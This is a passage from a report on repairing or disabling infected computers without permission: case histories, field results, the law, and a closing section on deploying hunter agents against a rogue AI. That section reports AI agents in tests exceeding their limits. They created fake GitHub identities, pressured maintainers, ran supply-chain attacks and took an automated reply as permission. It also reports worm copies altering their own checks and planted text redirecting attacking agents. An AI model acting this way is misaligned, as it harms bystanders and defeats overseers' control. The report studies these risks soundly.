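| Walled garden | 92% of infections gone within 14 days |
| E-mail only | No measurable difference from the control group |
| Nothing (control group and two comparison networks) | 58% to 74% of infections gone |

The walled garden therefore removed 18 to 34 more infections in every 100 than leaving customers alone. It changed nothing on the customer's device, and the customer knew who was responsible.

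Most infections in the last row ended without any help, probably because the devices restarted. A vigilante who attacked 100 infected cameras and found 70 of them clean two weeks later might therefore have achieved nothing.

Only 5% of the customers who got rid of Mirai had another infection in the next five months. In the researchers' laboratory, however, Mirai reinfected real devices within minutes of their being connected. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the difference. The low rate in homes was even harder to explain because some customers said in interviews that they had tried to fix the problem by running antivirus software on their PCs, which could not have affected a camera. If ordinary homes really are this resistant to reinfection, Hajime's constant guarding of a device may be less valuable than the laboratory tests suggest.

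Disconnecting a customer may also disable a telephone or alarm system that relies on the internet, and the provider has to handle the resulting support calls. Cetin and colleagues doubted that many providers would adopt the method, because the provider pays for the support while the benefit goes mostly to strangers whom the botnet would have attacked.

### Which features go with low reported harm

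There are no public reports of the authorised operations causing damage on the scale of Welchia or BrickerBot. These operations share several features, and the private cases have only some of them.

| Case | Known list of targets | Size of the change | Testing reported | Named operator | Stopping rule | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised operations | Machines with one particular infection | Mostly one deletion or a blocked port | In most of the recent US cases | Yes | Court order or warrant expires | None made public |
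| Operation IXIM | Machines that called abandoned addresses | One service disabled | Not described | Yes, but only afterwards | Stopped when few machines were left | None made public |
| MikroTik hacker | No, searched for vulnerable routers | Firewall rules added | Not described | First name only | Unknown | Angry owners |
| Hajime | No, tried random addresses | Ports blocked, worm left running | Unknown | No | None known | None measured |
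| Welchia | No, scanned blocks of addresses | Patch, restart, worm and back door | Unknown | No | Deleted itself in 2004 | Severe network outages |
| BrickerBot | Exposed devices with weak passwords | Often destroyed the device | Unknown | No | Its author retired | Dead or disabled devices |

Welchia's stopping rule ended the damage but was not enough to make the worm safe. Hajime and the MikroTik hacker had no public operator or known list of targets, yet they caused little recorded harm. Every low-harm case made a small change that left the device in service. This is probably the most important feature in the table and the easiest to explain, since a repair that alters one setting has fewer ways to go wrong.

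A list of targets keeps the repairer off networks that have no infected machines, such as the Navy's, and makes scanning unnecessary. Testing should reduce failures, but no case allows a comparison between a tested command and an untested one. Naming the operator cannot prevent a crash, but it gives the owner someone to complain to, which makes an absence of complaints better evidence that the repair did no harm.

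The authorised operations have nearly all of these features at once, so their record cannot show how much each contributed. They are also a favourable sample, because police act where they have captured a channel and the malware contains a convenient command, and they can decline a case where the repair looks dangerous. Failed attempts might never be announced. Three of the router operations also relied on changes that a restart or reset would undo, which limited both the possible damage and the benefit.

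No harm was reported from the 19,000 Coreflood uninstall commands. If each command had an independent chance of causing a problem and none did, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one in 6,300. But the computers belonged to 24 organisations, and computers in the same organisation tend to run the same software, so their failures may not be independent. Treating each organisation as a single trial, the same calculation only rules out a failure rate above roughly one in eight.

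Larger operations have weaker evidence about individual machines. Eye Security collected no data from the computers it updated, which protected their owners' privacy. But this left the firm with only one sign that an update had worked, which was that the computer stopped connecting, and that would also have happened if the update had permanently crashed it.

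## What the law says about repairing a stranger's machine

Computer crime laws generally require intent, which is separate from motive. Somebody who breaks into a router to install a patch intends to enter the router, and that is usually enough to make the break-in an offence, even if the motive is to help.

Robert Morris, who wrote the Internet Worm of 1988, argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove that he meant to stop computers working. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled that they only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation. The trial judge had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

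### Four laws

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It protects any computer used in or affecting commerce or communication between states or with other countries, so it covers practically every machine on the internet, including many abroad. Three of its offences concern damage:

- knowingly sending a program or command and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation
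- intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage
- intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss, even by accident

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Loss includes what the owner spends on finding out what happened and restoring the machine. Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it is a separate offence, even if nothing is damaged.

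A first offence of intentional damage carries up to ten years in prison if the damage affects ten or more computers in a year, costs at least $5,000, or disrupts someone's medical care. Nearly any worm would meet the first condition. Reckless damage carries up to five years under similar conditions, and accidental damage up to one year.

The Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, lists what prosecutors must prove for the most serious of these offences, and motive is not included. In its April 2015 guidance on responding to attacks, the Justice Department also warned companies against entering or damaging a system that seems to be attacking them. WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance on Cyber Incidents* quotes the warning that "[r]egardless of motive, doing so is likely illegal".

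Britain passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* to secure computer material "against unauthorised access or modification". Section 1 makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access, with up to two years in prison. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer, even temporarily, or to hinder access to its programs or data, or who is reckless about doing so. It carries up to ten years. In 2005 a London court fined Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, £400 under section 1. He had donated to an online charity appeal, come to suspect that the site was fake, and tried a simple test of its security.

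The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize several acts, including entering a system without right by getting past a security measure, altering or deleting data, and seriously hindering a system. States may leave out minor cases. The preamble exempts people who act without criminal intent and gives two examples, a person who did not know they lacked permission and a tester hired by the owner. Neither example covers someone who knowingly repairs a stranger's computer without permission.

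The Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty with about 80 member countries, requires its members to create similar offences. A country may choose to punish changes to data only when they cause serious harm. The convention's explanatory report treats inserting a virus as altering data.

### A patch, a blocked port and a dead camera

| Act | United States | United Kingdom | EU directive and Budapest Convention |
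|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a patch | Illegal entry if the repairer reads any information; damage is arguable if the patch works and clear if the machine crashes | Unauthorised access; also a section 3 offence if the repairer knew the patch might cause a failure and took the risk | Illegal access and alteration of data, subject to the exceptions for minor cases or lack of serious harm |
| Blocking a port | Probably intentional damage, because it makes a service unavailable | Hindering access, even if a restart undoes it | Alteration of data; interference with the system only if the effect is serious |
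| Bricking a device | Intentional damage | Intentional impairment | Interference with both data and the system |

A patch is the hardest of these to classify. A repairer could argue that replacing a faulty file does not impair the system's integrity. A prosecutor could answer that a system has integrity only if its owner controls what changes, and that the machine was unavailable for a few minutes while it restarted. No court seems to have settled the question for a patch that worked. But a repairer who enters without permission bears the risk of any failure, because the third American offence requires neither intent to cause damage nor carelessness.

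An uninvited repair could also accidentally cause expensive damage without breaking anything. A company that finds an unexplained program on its server will probably pay someone to investigate, and the American legal definition of loss includes that cost.

Blocking a port is easier to classify because it is meant to make a service unavailable. Hajime's author and Alexey, who added firewall rules to MikroTik routers, would say that they were shutting out criminals, but that motive doesn't change what they intended the block to do.

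Janit0r would have had no plausible defence under any of the four. He justified BrickerBot by arguing that the destruction was worth it, which meant admitting that it was intentional.

### Would the owner have agreed?

Some defenders of uninvited repair argue that a sensible owner would have agreed to it. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient on similar reasoning, but they do so because they cannot ask and waiting would be dangerous. Most owners of infected machines can be reached through their internet provider. Some would also refuse for good reasons, as the Navy would have if Welchia's author had asked to install a patch the Navy was still testing.

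A stronger argument is that people attacked by infected machines may defend themselves. Older law allows some self-help of this kind. In England and much of the United States, someone suffering from a nuisance on a neighbour's land may sometimes enter the land and end it, usually after giving warning and without doing more damage than necessary. CRclean, the unreleased counter-worm designed to enter only machines that had just attacked it, comes closest to this. The argument doesn't apply to Welchia, which attacked any machine that answered a ping.

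Computer crime laws contain no right to repair a stranger's machine uninvited. A repairer might plead necessity, a general defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Courts usually expect an immediate danger and no lawful alternative, and in the case of an infected computer, the internet provider could have filtered the traffic or cut the customer off. Nobody seems to have tried the defence in court for a counter-worm.

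Operation IXIM raises a different question about permission because the computers were requesting software, so Eye Security did not have to break in. But the owners had at most permitted updates from the program's developers. American law covers harmful transmissions even without a break-in, and Dutch law makes it an offence to intentionally and unlawfully alter or disable another person's data. The Hacker News does not report what legal advice the firm received.

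### Who has gone to court

Nobody has publicly identified who wrote Welchia, BrickerBot or Hajime, and no charges against them are publicly known. They may have hidden well, and police may have had more harmful targets, so the lack of charges is weak evidence that the authorities tolerated them. Janit0r, who claimed responsibility for BrickerBot, gave the danger to himself as one of his reasons for stopping.

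Jeffrey Lee Parson, by contrast, was easy to find. He released a variant of Blaster on 12 August 2003, and the FBI arrested him that month, when he was 18. The Department of Justice charged him under the damage provisions described above and alleged that the harm far exceeded the $5,000 threshold. Its *Minnesota Man Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2005) reports that he was also sentenced to three years of supervised release and 100 hours of community service. According to the NZ Herald, attackers used his variant against more than 48,000 computers, and he could have received 37 months in prison. The judge gave him less partly because of his neglectful upbringing.

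Parson had only modified somebody else's worm. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted when he was arrested that the original author was still unknown. That November Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the original author's conviction, and nobody has publicly collected it. Microsoft offered no reward for Welchia's author.

In 2001, Max Butler received 18 months, the same sentence Parson got for an attack, for the worm that had closed a hole in military computers three years earlier. The comparison is rough, because Butler had left himself a back door and Parson was a teenager, but Butler clearly did not get much leniency for the repair.

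The other useful case is the German prosecution of Sven Jaschan, who wrote Netsky, an e-mail worm that removed two rival worms, MyDoom and Bagle. He then wrote Sasser, which crashed Windows computers around the world. He was 17 when he wrote both. In 2005 a court in Verden convicted him of computer sabotage and altering data, and gave him a suspended sentence of 21 months. Because the sentence covered both worms, it does not show how the court would have treated Netsky alone.

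### Warrants, and what they leave out

The American law exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but the FBI still needs a judge's permission to search somebody's computer. For a long time, botnet searches were awkward because a magistrate could normally approve searches only in his or her own district, and the United States has 94 districts.

Since 1 December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one magistrate approve remote searches in many districts if someone has used technology to hide where the computer is, or if investigators are looking into computer damage that has affected machines in five or more districts. The FBI first used the second provision in April 2017, against the Kelihos botnet. When it replaced the Coreflood botnet's servers in 2011, it relied on a civil court order meant to stop a continuing fraud.

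Google warned in 2015 that the change might lead to searches of computers outside the United States. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block it in 2016, arguing that it would let one judge authorise the hacking of thousands or even millions of computers, most of them belonging to victims of the crime. The Justice Department replied that it would otherwise have to apply to dozens of courts for the same warrant while the botnet kept running. It also said that the change affected only which judge could hear the application, not the constitutional limits on searches.

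They also objected to how officers notify owners. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, which they may do electronically, and a judge can let them delay. In the Exchange operation, the FBI e-mailed owners whose addresses it could find and asked internet providers to notify the rest. Someone who gets an unexpected e-mail saying that the FBI has been inside his server has good reason to think it is a fraud, so he may remain uninformed even after a reasonable effort to notify him.

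The rule lets officers search a computer and "seize or copy" information on it, but those words do not clearly cover every repair. Deleting a web shell after copying it fits them fairly well. Closing a port or changing a setting fits less well, although judges have approved both. The provision for botnets applies to machines that a criminal has already damaged, so it offers no clear basis for patching a vulnerable computer that has not been damaged. This may help to explain why the FBI's operations usually left the original weakness open.

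In the Netherlands, a law known as Computer Crime Act III has let police enter a suspect's device remotely since March 2019, and in serious cases make data on it inaccessible. A prosecutor must order the operation and an examining judge must approve it. The device must be one the suspect uses, which plainly covers a botnet's control server. Police can argue that a criminal also uses the infected computers he controls, but this is less obvious because they belong to other people.

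Japan's NOTICE survey, which began in February 2019, looks for devices with weak passwords. The state research institute that runs it tries common passwords on cameras and routers in Japan, and internet providers warn the customers whose devices accept one. Trying the passwords would normally be illegal, so parliament first amended the institute's governing law. The survey does not change the devices, and their owners have to make the repairs.

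Japan's active cyber defence law of May 2025 allows the police, and in the most serious cases the armed forces, to enter and disable a computer that someone is using in an attack, including a computer abroad. An independent commission must normally approve the action first, though officials can notify it afterwards in an emergency. The law takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so some of the computers disabled under the law will probably belong to other victims.

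### Machines in another country

A court order protects a repairer only under the law of the country that issued it. The Budapest Convention lets an investigator in one country read data stored in another without asking the second country's government, but only if the data are public or someone entitled to disclose them agrees. It has no equivalent rule for changing the data.

When infected computers are spread across several countries, the FBI has usually limited its commands to those in the United States. France went further in 2019, when the gendarmerie removed Retadup from infected computers, many of them in Latin America. Later that year, the French defence ministry published its position that a foreign state breaches French sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory by digital means. Britain's attorney general had said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule of that kind. Governments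 have complained very little about these clean-ups, but that does not mean they consented.

Sekoia handled PlugX more carefully by letting each country decide about its own machines. This took longer, and the firm could not include countries that did not reply.

A private company can also go to court, as Microsoft has done since 2010, suing botnet operators to gain control of their web addresses. In its 2013 case against the Citadel botnet, Microsoft also sent infected computers a new settings file, with an American judge's approval, so that they could reach antivirus websites again. Roman Hüssy, who ran the Swiss malware-tracking site abuse.ch, objected that changing somebody's computer without consent was illegal in most countries. He had a point, since an American judge could not give permission for a computer owner in Zurich.

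Someone who runs a control server can look up where a computer seems to be before answering it, but someone who releases a self-copying worm cannot. Weaver and Ellis warned that a worm that picks addresses at random soon crosses borders. Aitel's approval server was meant to solve this problem, but only for networks whose owners had agreed in advance.

### Paying for mistakes

The American law lets victims sue for compensation, but on stricter terms than prosecutors face. Damage to ten or more computers is enough for a serious criminal charge but not for a lawsuit. A claimant normally needs to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, or a graver harm such as physical injury. Sierra Tel could have shown such losses after its customers' modems failed, but the owner of one bricked camera almost certainly could not. Claimants also have only two years to sue, a short time to identify an anonymous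 worm author.

Janit0r hoped for lawsuits against the makers of insecure devices, but the same provision rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware and software. Owners would have to rely on other laws, such as those on defective products.

Suing the government for a failed official repair is also difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by federal officials, but excludes harm that results from policy judgements or is suffered in a foreign country. An American whose router the FBI broke might have a case if an agent sent the wrong command, but a weaker one if the agent followed an approved plan. No such claim has become public, so nobody knows how a court would distinguish these situations.

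### Prosecutors who choose not to charge

Motive can still affect whether a case reaches court. In May 2022 the Department of Justice (2022) told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines to include the "correction" of a flaw as well as testing and investigation. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid any harm and use the findings mainly to make that kind of device safer. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), federal prosecutors should drop a case if the evidence shows that the person did such research and intended to.

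The word "correction" does not protect a repairer by itself, because the policy also has a condition about harm. BrickerBot fails that condition. A worm would have trouble meeting it too, because its author cannot test it on every machine it will enter. Somebody who patched a few routers by hand and published what he found would have a better argument, but he would still be relying on a policy that a later administration can withdraw and that does not bind state prosecutors, foreign courts or an owner who wants to sue.

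Dutch prosecutors weigh similar considerations, including whether the hacker acted in the public interest and went no further than necessary. In 2020 they decided not to charge Victor Gevers, the researcher who had confirmed janit0r as BrickerBot's author, after he guessed the password to Donald Trump's Twitter account and logged in. Gevers had reported the weakness but had not tried to fix it.

### American bills to license private action

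The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill, which Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced in 2017, would have given victims of an intrusion a defence to criminal charges if they entered the attacker's computer to identify him, disrupt the attack or watch what he did, provided they notified the FBI first. Supporters argued that the police could not keep up and that victims were well placed to respond quickly. Opponents feared that companies would blame the wrong people, attack hijacked machines belonging to bystanders, and provoke foreign governments.

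The bill would not have helped someone who wrote a counter-worm. It offered a legal defence to people protecting their own networks, but not to anyone who destroyed data on other people's computers, and those it covered could still be sued. Graves introduced it again in 2019. Rudolph, a Canadian commentator, notes that earlier proposals of this kind stalled in Congress.

More recent bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships capture enemy vessels. According to Lawfare, the United States last issued one in 1815. Representative David Schweikert's Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, introduced in August 2025, would let the president license companies to pursue cybercriminals abroad. Lawfare called this power "wonderfully broad". heise online's *Cyber pirates* reports three further objections: licence holders might not obey the rules, there would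 be no way to compensate innocent victims, and another country might treat an intrusion as aggression.

In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a more detailed version, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (U.S. Senate). The Act's justification is that criminals can steal, launder and cash out money within hours. In *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026), Lee calls the people he wants to license "American digital privateers".

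The president would choose the targets, who must be foreign and on a public list. Licence holders could use malware against the targets' property and infrastructure outside the United States. Each holder would have to post a bond, keep a log for five years and avoid knowingly acting against Americans. These rules partly address the complaint about control. But the bill does little for innocent victims, because it bars lawsuits over anything the licence expressly authorises and has no provision for paying a forfeited bond to the person harmed.

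It is also unclear whether the bill covers botnets. Its definition of cyber operations includes attacks on systems "belonging or affiliated with" the listed criminals. A hijacked camera in Brazil does not belong to them, but a licence holder might call it affiliated. On that reading, the bill could authorise an attack much like BrickerBot on foreign owners' devices, and those owners could not sue in an American court. The licence would not protect the holder from prosecution in Brazil.

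Both versions went to the committees that handle foreign affairs, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5000 (119th)* (2026) and its page on the House bill. At the end of August, PolicyRisk's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* still listed the House bill as introduced, and Schweikert's bill was also still in committee. No American law therefore lets a private person repair or disable a stranger's machine on their own judgement.

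### The British argument over a defence

British campaigners want a more modest change that would protect people who look for security weaknesses. NCC Group, a security firm, complains that the 1990 Act prohibits unauthorised access "irrespective of intent or motive". In a House of Lords debate in January 2025, the Earl of Erroll said the law had left "no defence against being a good guy", apparently referring to its rules on hacking tools. Lord Clement-Jones supported changing the law (Hansard, 2025).

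Security minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defence in December 2025, and the government announced in May 2026 that it would update the Act. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the defence would cover only scanning (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify, about 300 people in an industry of nearly 70,000.

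The critics say that owners rarely act on a report without proof, and that the accreditation rule shuts out academics, hobbyists and small firms. They also point to Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States, which have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble convicting criminals. The government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give malicious hackers legal cover. The Home Office says it wants to balance legitimate research against national security and is still refining the proposal.

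In *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, published in July 2026, the CyberUp Campaign still expected reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a forthcoming National Security Bill, separate from the National Security (State Threats) Bill that became law that month. Even the defence that campaigners want would mainly protect finding and reporting a flaw, so a researcher who also installed the patch would still fall under section 3 of the Act.

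Accredited researchers would also have to carry out their tests personally. Many now use AI agents to search for vulnerabilities with little supervision, and The Record reports that the plans do not address whether a test run by such an agent would meet this requirement.

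## Sending software agents after rogue AI: scenario studies and experiments

Blaster and Mirai did only what they were programmed to do. A rogue AI, an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, could change its methods while people tried to remove it. A few researchers have asked whether another program could spread across networks and hunt it down. No public record describes a working program of this kind. The evidence comes from a policy paper, some role-playing exercises and tests of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions.

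### Three emergency options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published in November 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, assesses emergency measures for only the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice, with effects everywhere. He therefore leaves out local responses such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he expects them to be a critical part of any overall strategy.

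One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. Power grids might fail, but buildings would shield much of the equipment inside, including the computers in data centres. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

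Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer thinks the most practical method may be to disable the root servers at the top of the internet's naming system, because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. But most lookups would keep working for about a day from stored copies, and an AI could bypass the naming system by using numerical addresses. Physically disconnecting the network would be much harder, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points by one count and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. A shutdown would also leave every existing copy of the AI running, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet.

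Vermeer's remaining option is to send AI tools after the rogue AI, either to starve it of computing power or to remove it.

### Digital vermin

Vermeer credits the first idea, "digital vermin", to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. Digital vermin would be self-copying programs that adapted to each new computing environment and used up its processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to be able to break into computers, keep running there, and change themselves well enough to compete with the AI. Ideally they would have a built-in off switch.

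Digital vermin would take processing power from computer owners as well as from the AI. Bontchev objected to good viruses partly because every copy wastes resources, and digital vermin would be designed to waste them. A hospital computer full of digital vermin would be of little use to the hospital, even if the AI had never reached it.

An off switch would let people clear away the vermin once the danger had passed. Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because slowing the AI might matter more during the crisis than cleaning up afterwards. The rogue AI might also find the switch and use it. Police have shut down malware this way, using Coreflood's own stop command and PlugX's self-delete command. A digital signature, like the one that protects Hajime's updates, would make a stop order hard to forge. It would not help if the rogue AI stole the signing key, or if it controlled the computer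 a copy was running on and could alter the copy directly.

### Hunter/killer AI

Hunter/killer AI would look for the rogue AI on each computer it had reached and remove it. Vermeer gives three minimum requirements:

- It must be able to break into computers and keep running on them.
- It must be able to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power.
- It must stay under human control or reliably share human aims.

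Vermeer doubts that one program could both beat a rogue AI and stay under control. A hunter program that needed a person's approval for each step, or could touch only the computers on a fixed list, might be too slow or too limited to catch an AI that acts without asking anybody. Removing those limits could mean releasing a second AI that nobody could reliably stop. Another AI could supervise the hunter, but Vermeer points out that this might also restrict the hunter too much for it to win.

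Greater computing power might make up for the restraints on the hunter. A government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal processing time from scattered, defended machines. This would help only if an AI with more computing power is better at this kind of fight, which Vermeer explicitly assumes.

He concludes that AI tools look more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown and would do less damage, but he calls them highly speculative. This is a modest endorsement, since the other two options are very poor. He also sketches a sequence in which AI tools go first, a shutdown follows and a pulse is the last resort. The shutdown would cut the hunter off from the people controlling it, so any copies still running would have to act alone.

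None of Vermeer's requirements concerns the computers' owners, although both tools would begin by breaking into their machines, often in countries where American warrants do not apply.

### The exercises: who is attacking?

Before that paper appeared, RAND had run officials and analysts through a similar crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. About 50 participants played the US president's senior security advisers.

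In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin disrupted vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

The players found that they could not choose a response until they knew who was attacking. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, players in all four runs wanted a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also looked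 for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attack might have reached.

A hunter would make this harder, because it would enter foreign computers by the same methods as an attacker, and the governments concerned would have to work out who had sent it and why. Janit0r had a similar worry, that people would blame China for his attack on Indian modems. The question of who is behind an AI agent's attack has already come up. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by autonomous AI agents. The AI developer OpenAI confirmed only later that the agents had broken out of one of its own security tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

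In the second half of every run, players wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The exercise is good evidence of what officials would ask for in a crisis, but it cannot show whether a counterattack would work because the players did not face an actual AI.

Players in two runs also discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others answered that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery and could make the damage worse. They did not agree, and their dispute resembles the one over BrickerBot.

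### A worm that works out its own attacks

The exercises assumed an AI that could spread by itself. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that they had built a small one. The researchers had designed it to spread, so it was not a rogue AI.

Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching the holes they use is enough to stop them. This worm used a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can also write code, to examine each machine and work out an attack for it. Anyone could download the model, and it ran on a single powerful graphics processor, the kind of chip most AI programs use. When the worm took over a machine with such a chip, it could run its own copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their questions to that model. Because the worm ran the model on machines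 it had taken over, no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account.

The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4, or about 62% of the network. Only 44% of its attempts to take control succeeded, but different copies kept returning to the difficult machines. The worm also got into three extra machines through flaws that became public after the model's training had ended, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts with the help of published descriptions of the flaws.

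The test network was easy to infect. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine and left out security software that would have acted against the worm, and any machine could reach any other. In the main runs, the worm also used processing power from a shared pool outside the network, so it never had to set up its own model. In a separate test, it succeeded in setting one up in about 69% of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the speeds they measured may be optimistic. The experiment shows that a small, freely available model can drive a worm, but it gives much less evidence of how far one would spread on a well-defended network.

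Copies of the worm sometimes altered a security check in their own software. Guan and colleagues therefore enforced the experiment's limits from the computers that hosted the virtual machines, which the worm could not reach. They also confirmed each infection by inspecting the machine separately, rather than relying on the worm's own records of its progress. A repairer's own count is weak evidence, as janit0r's was, and the count from a hunter that can rewrite its software would be weaker still.

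Most of the defences they recommend are conventional, such as dividing networks into sections, checking identity at every request and patching faster. They also suggest adapting the worm so that organisations can use the same kind of reasoning to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. This is close to Aitel's nematodes, except that a language model does the work that Aitel had to program in advance.

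### Decoys that give an attacking agent orders

A defender might not have to chase an attacking agent. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024), a master's thesis at Cambridge, began by testing whether AI models that anyone could download were able to carry out cyberattacks. On practice machines from a commercial training site, the best of these models matched a leading commercial model at simple attacks that used common tools against known flaws.

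Heckel then placed honeypots among the targets. An attacking agent reads what its tools report about a machine and can mistake text planted there for an instruction. Heckel found that such text could stop an attack, and he argued that it could also make the agent run commands on the attacker's computer. Stopping an agent that has attacked a decoy is ordinary defence, but running commands on the attacker's computer is much closer to hacking back, and that computer may belong to another victim.

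Heckel expected downloadable models would soon be able to run complex attacks with little supervision. Guan and colleagues demonstrated much of that within two years, with copies that also launched further copies. Heckel's countermeasure is harder to judge today, because he tested it on models from 2024 and the same text may not work on newer ones.

Attacking agents have since used the method themselves. CyberScoop reports that during security tests in July 2026, an agent left instructions in places where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. A hunter would be exposed to this kind of trap because it would have to read files and messages on computers that a rogue AI controlled.

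### Breaking in and staying in bounds

Vermeer assumed that a hunter would be good at breaking into computers, because the rogue AI it was chasing would already have that skill. Later tests support this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in December 2026. Two OpenAI models took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

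The test also weakens the argument that a hunter could win through computing power. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to take over the network, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Guan and colleagues argue from their own results that the software built around a model limits attacking agents more than the model's raw ability does. A rogue AI with a better model or better software might beat a hunter that had many more computers.

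The evidence on whether a hunter agent could be controlled is less favorable. In 122 cyber tests, AISI found 19 actions, across 10 runs, that went beyond the limits it had set. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They happened on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026, and most were part of one sustained series of actions by a single agent. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to manipulate people who maintained software there.

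AISI lists a gap in the agents' instructions as a possible cause of the problem. OpenAI explains that AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had given them internet access to download tools, but had not explicitly said how they could use that access. A hunter's instructions would also have gaps, since nobody could describe in advance every system it might come across.

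The clean-up was a small example of authorised repair, and it did not require sending another agent after the original ones. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

In September 2026 AISI published a second study, this time run in a simulation with the software that normally blocks cyberattacks switched off. It measured how often an agent completed an attack on targets outside its assignment through software those targets rely on, known as a supply-chain attack.

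| Model | Runs with a completed attack outside the assignment | Asked for permission first? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | Never |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Never |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Often |

AISI then tightened the instructions to allow attacks only on a named set of local systems. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. When it requested permission, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

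The rise from one model to the next fits Vermeer's worry that capability and control may conflict. The evidence is limited, because the table covers three models from one company, and the models may have behaved differently if they noticed signs of a simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a contrary result from OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary use, in which the more capable GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

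Even the better figure would be a problem for a hunter. Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. A hunter with the same rate of serious misconduct would go wrong on about 60 of every 100,000 computers it visited, and its work would be much riskier than most of the tasks in OpenAI's simulation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, warns in its list of changes that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

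### What the worm record means for a hunter

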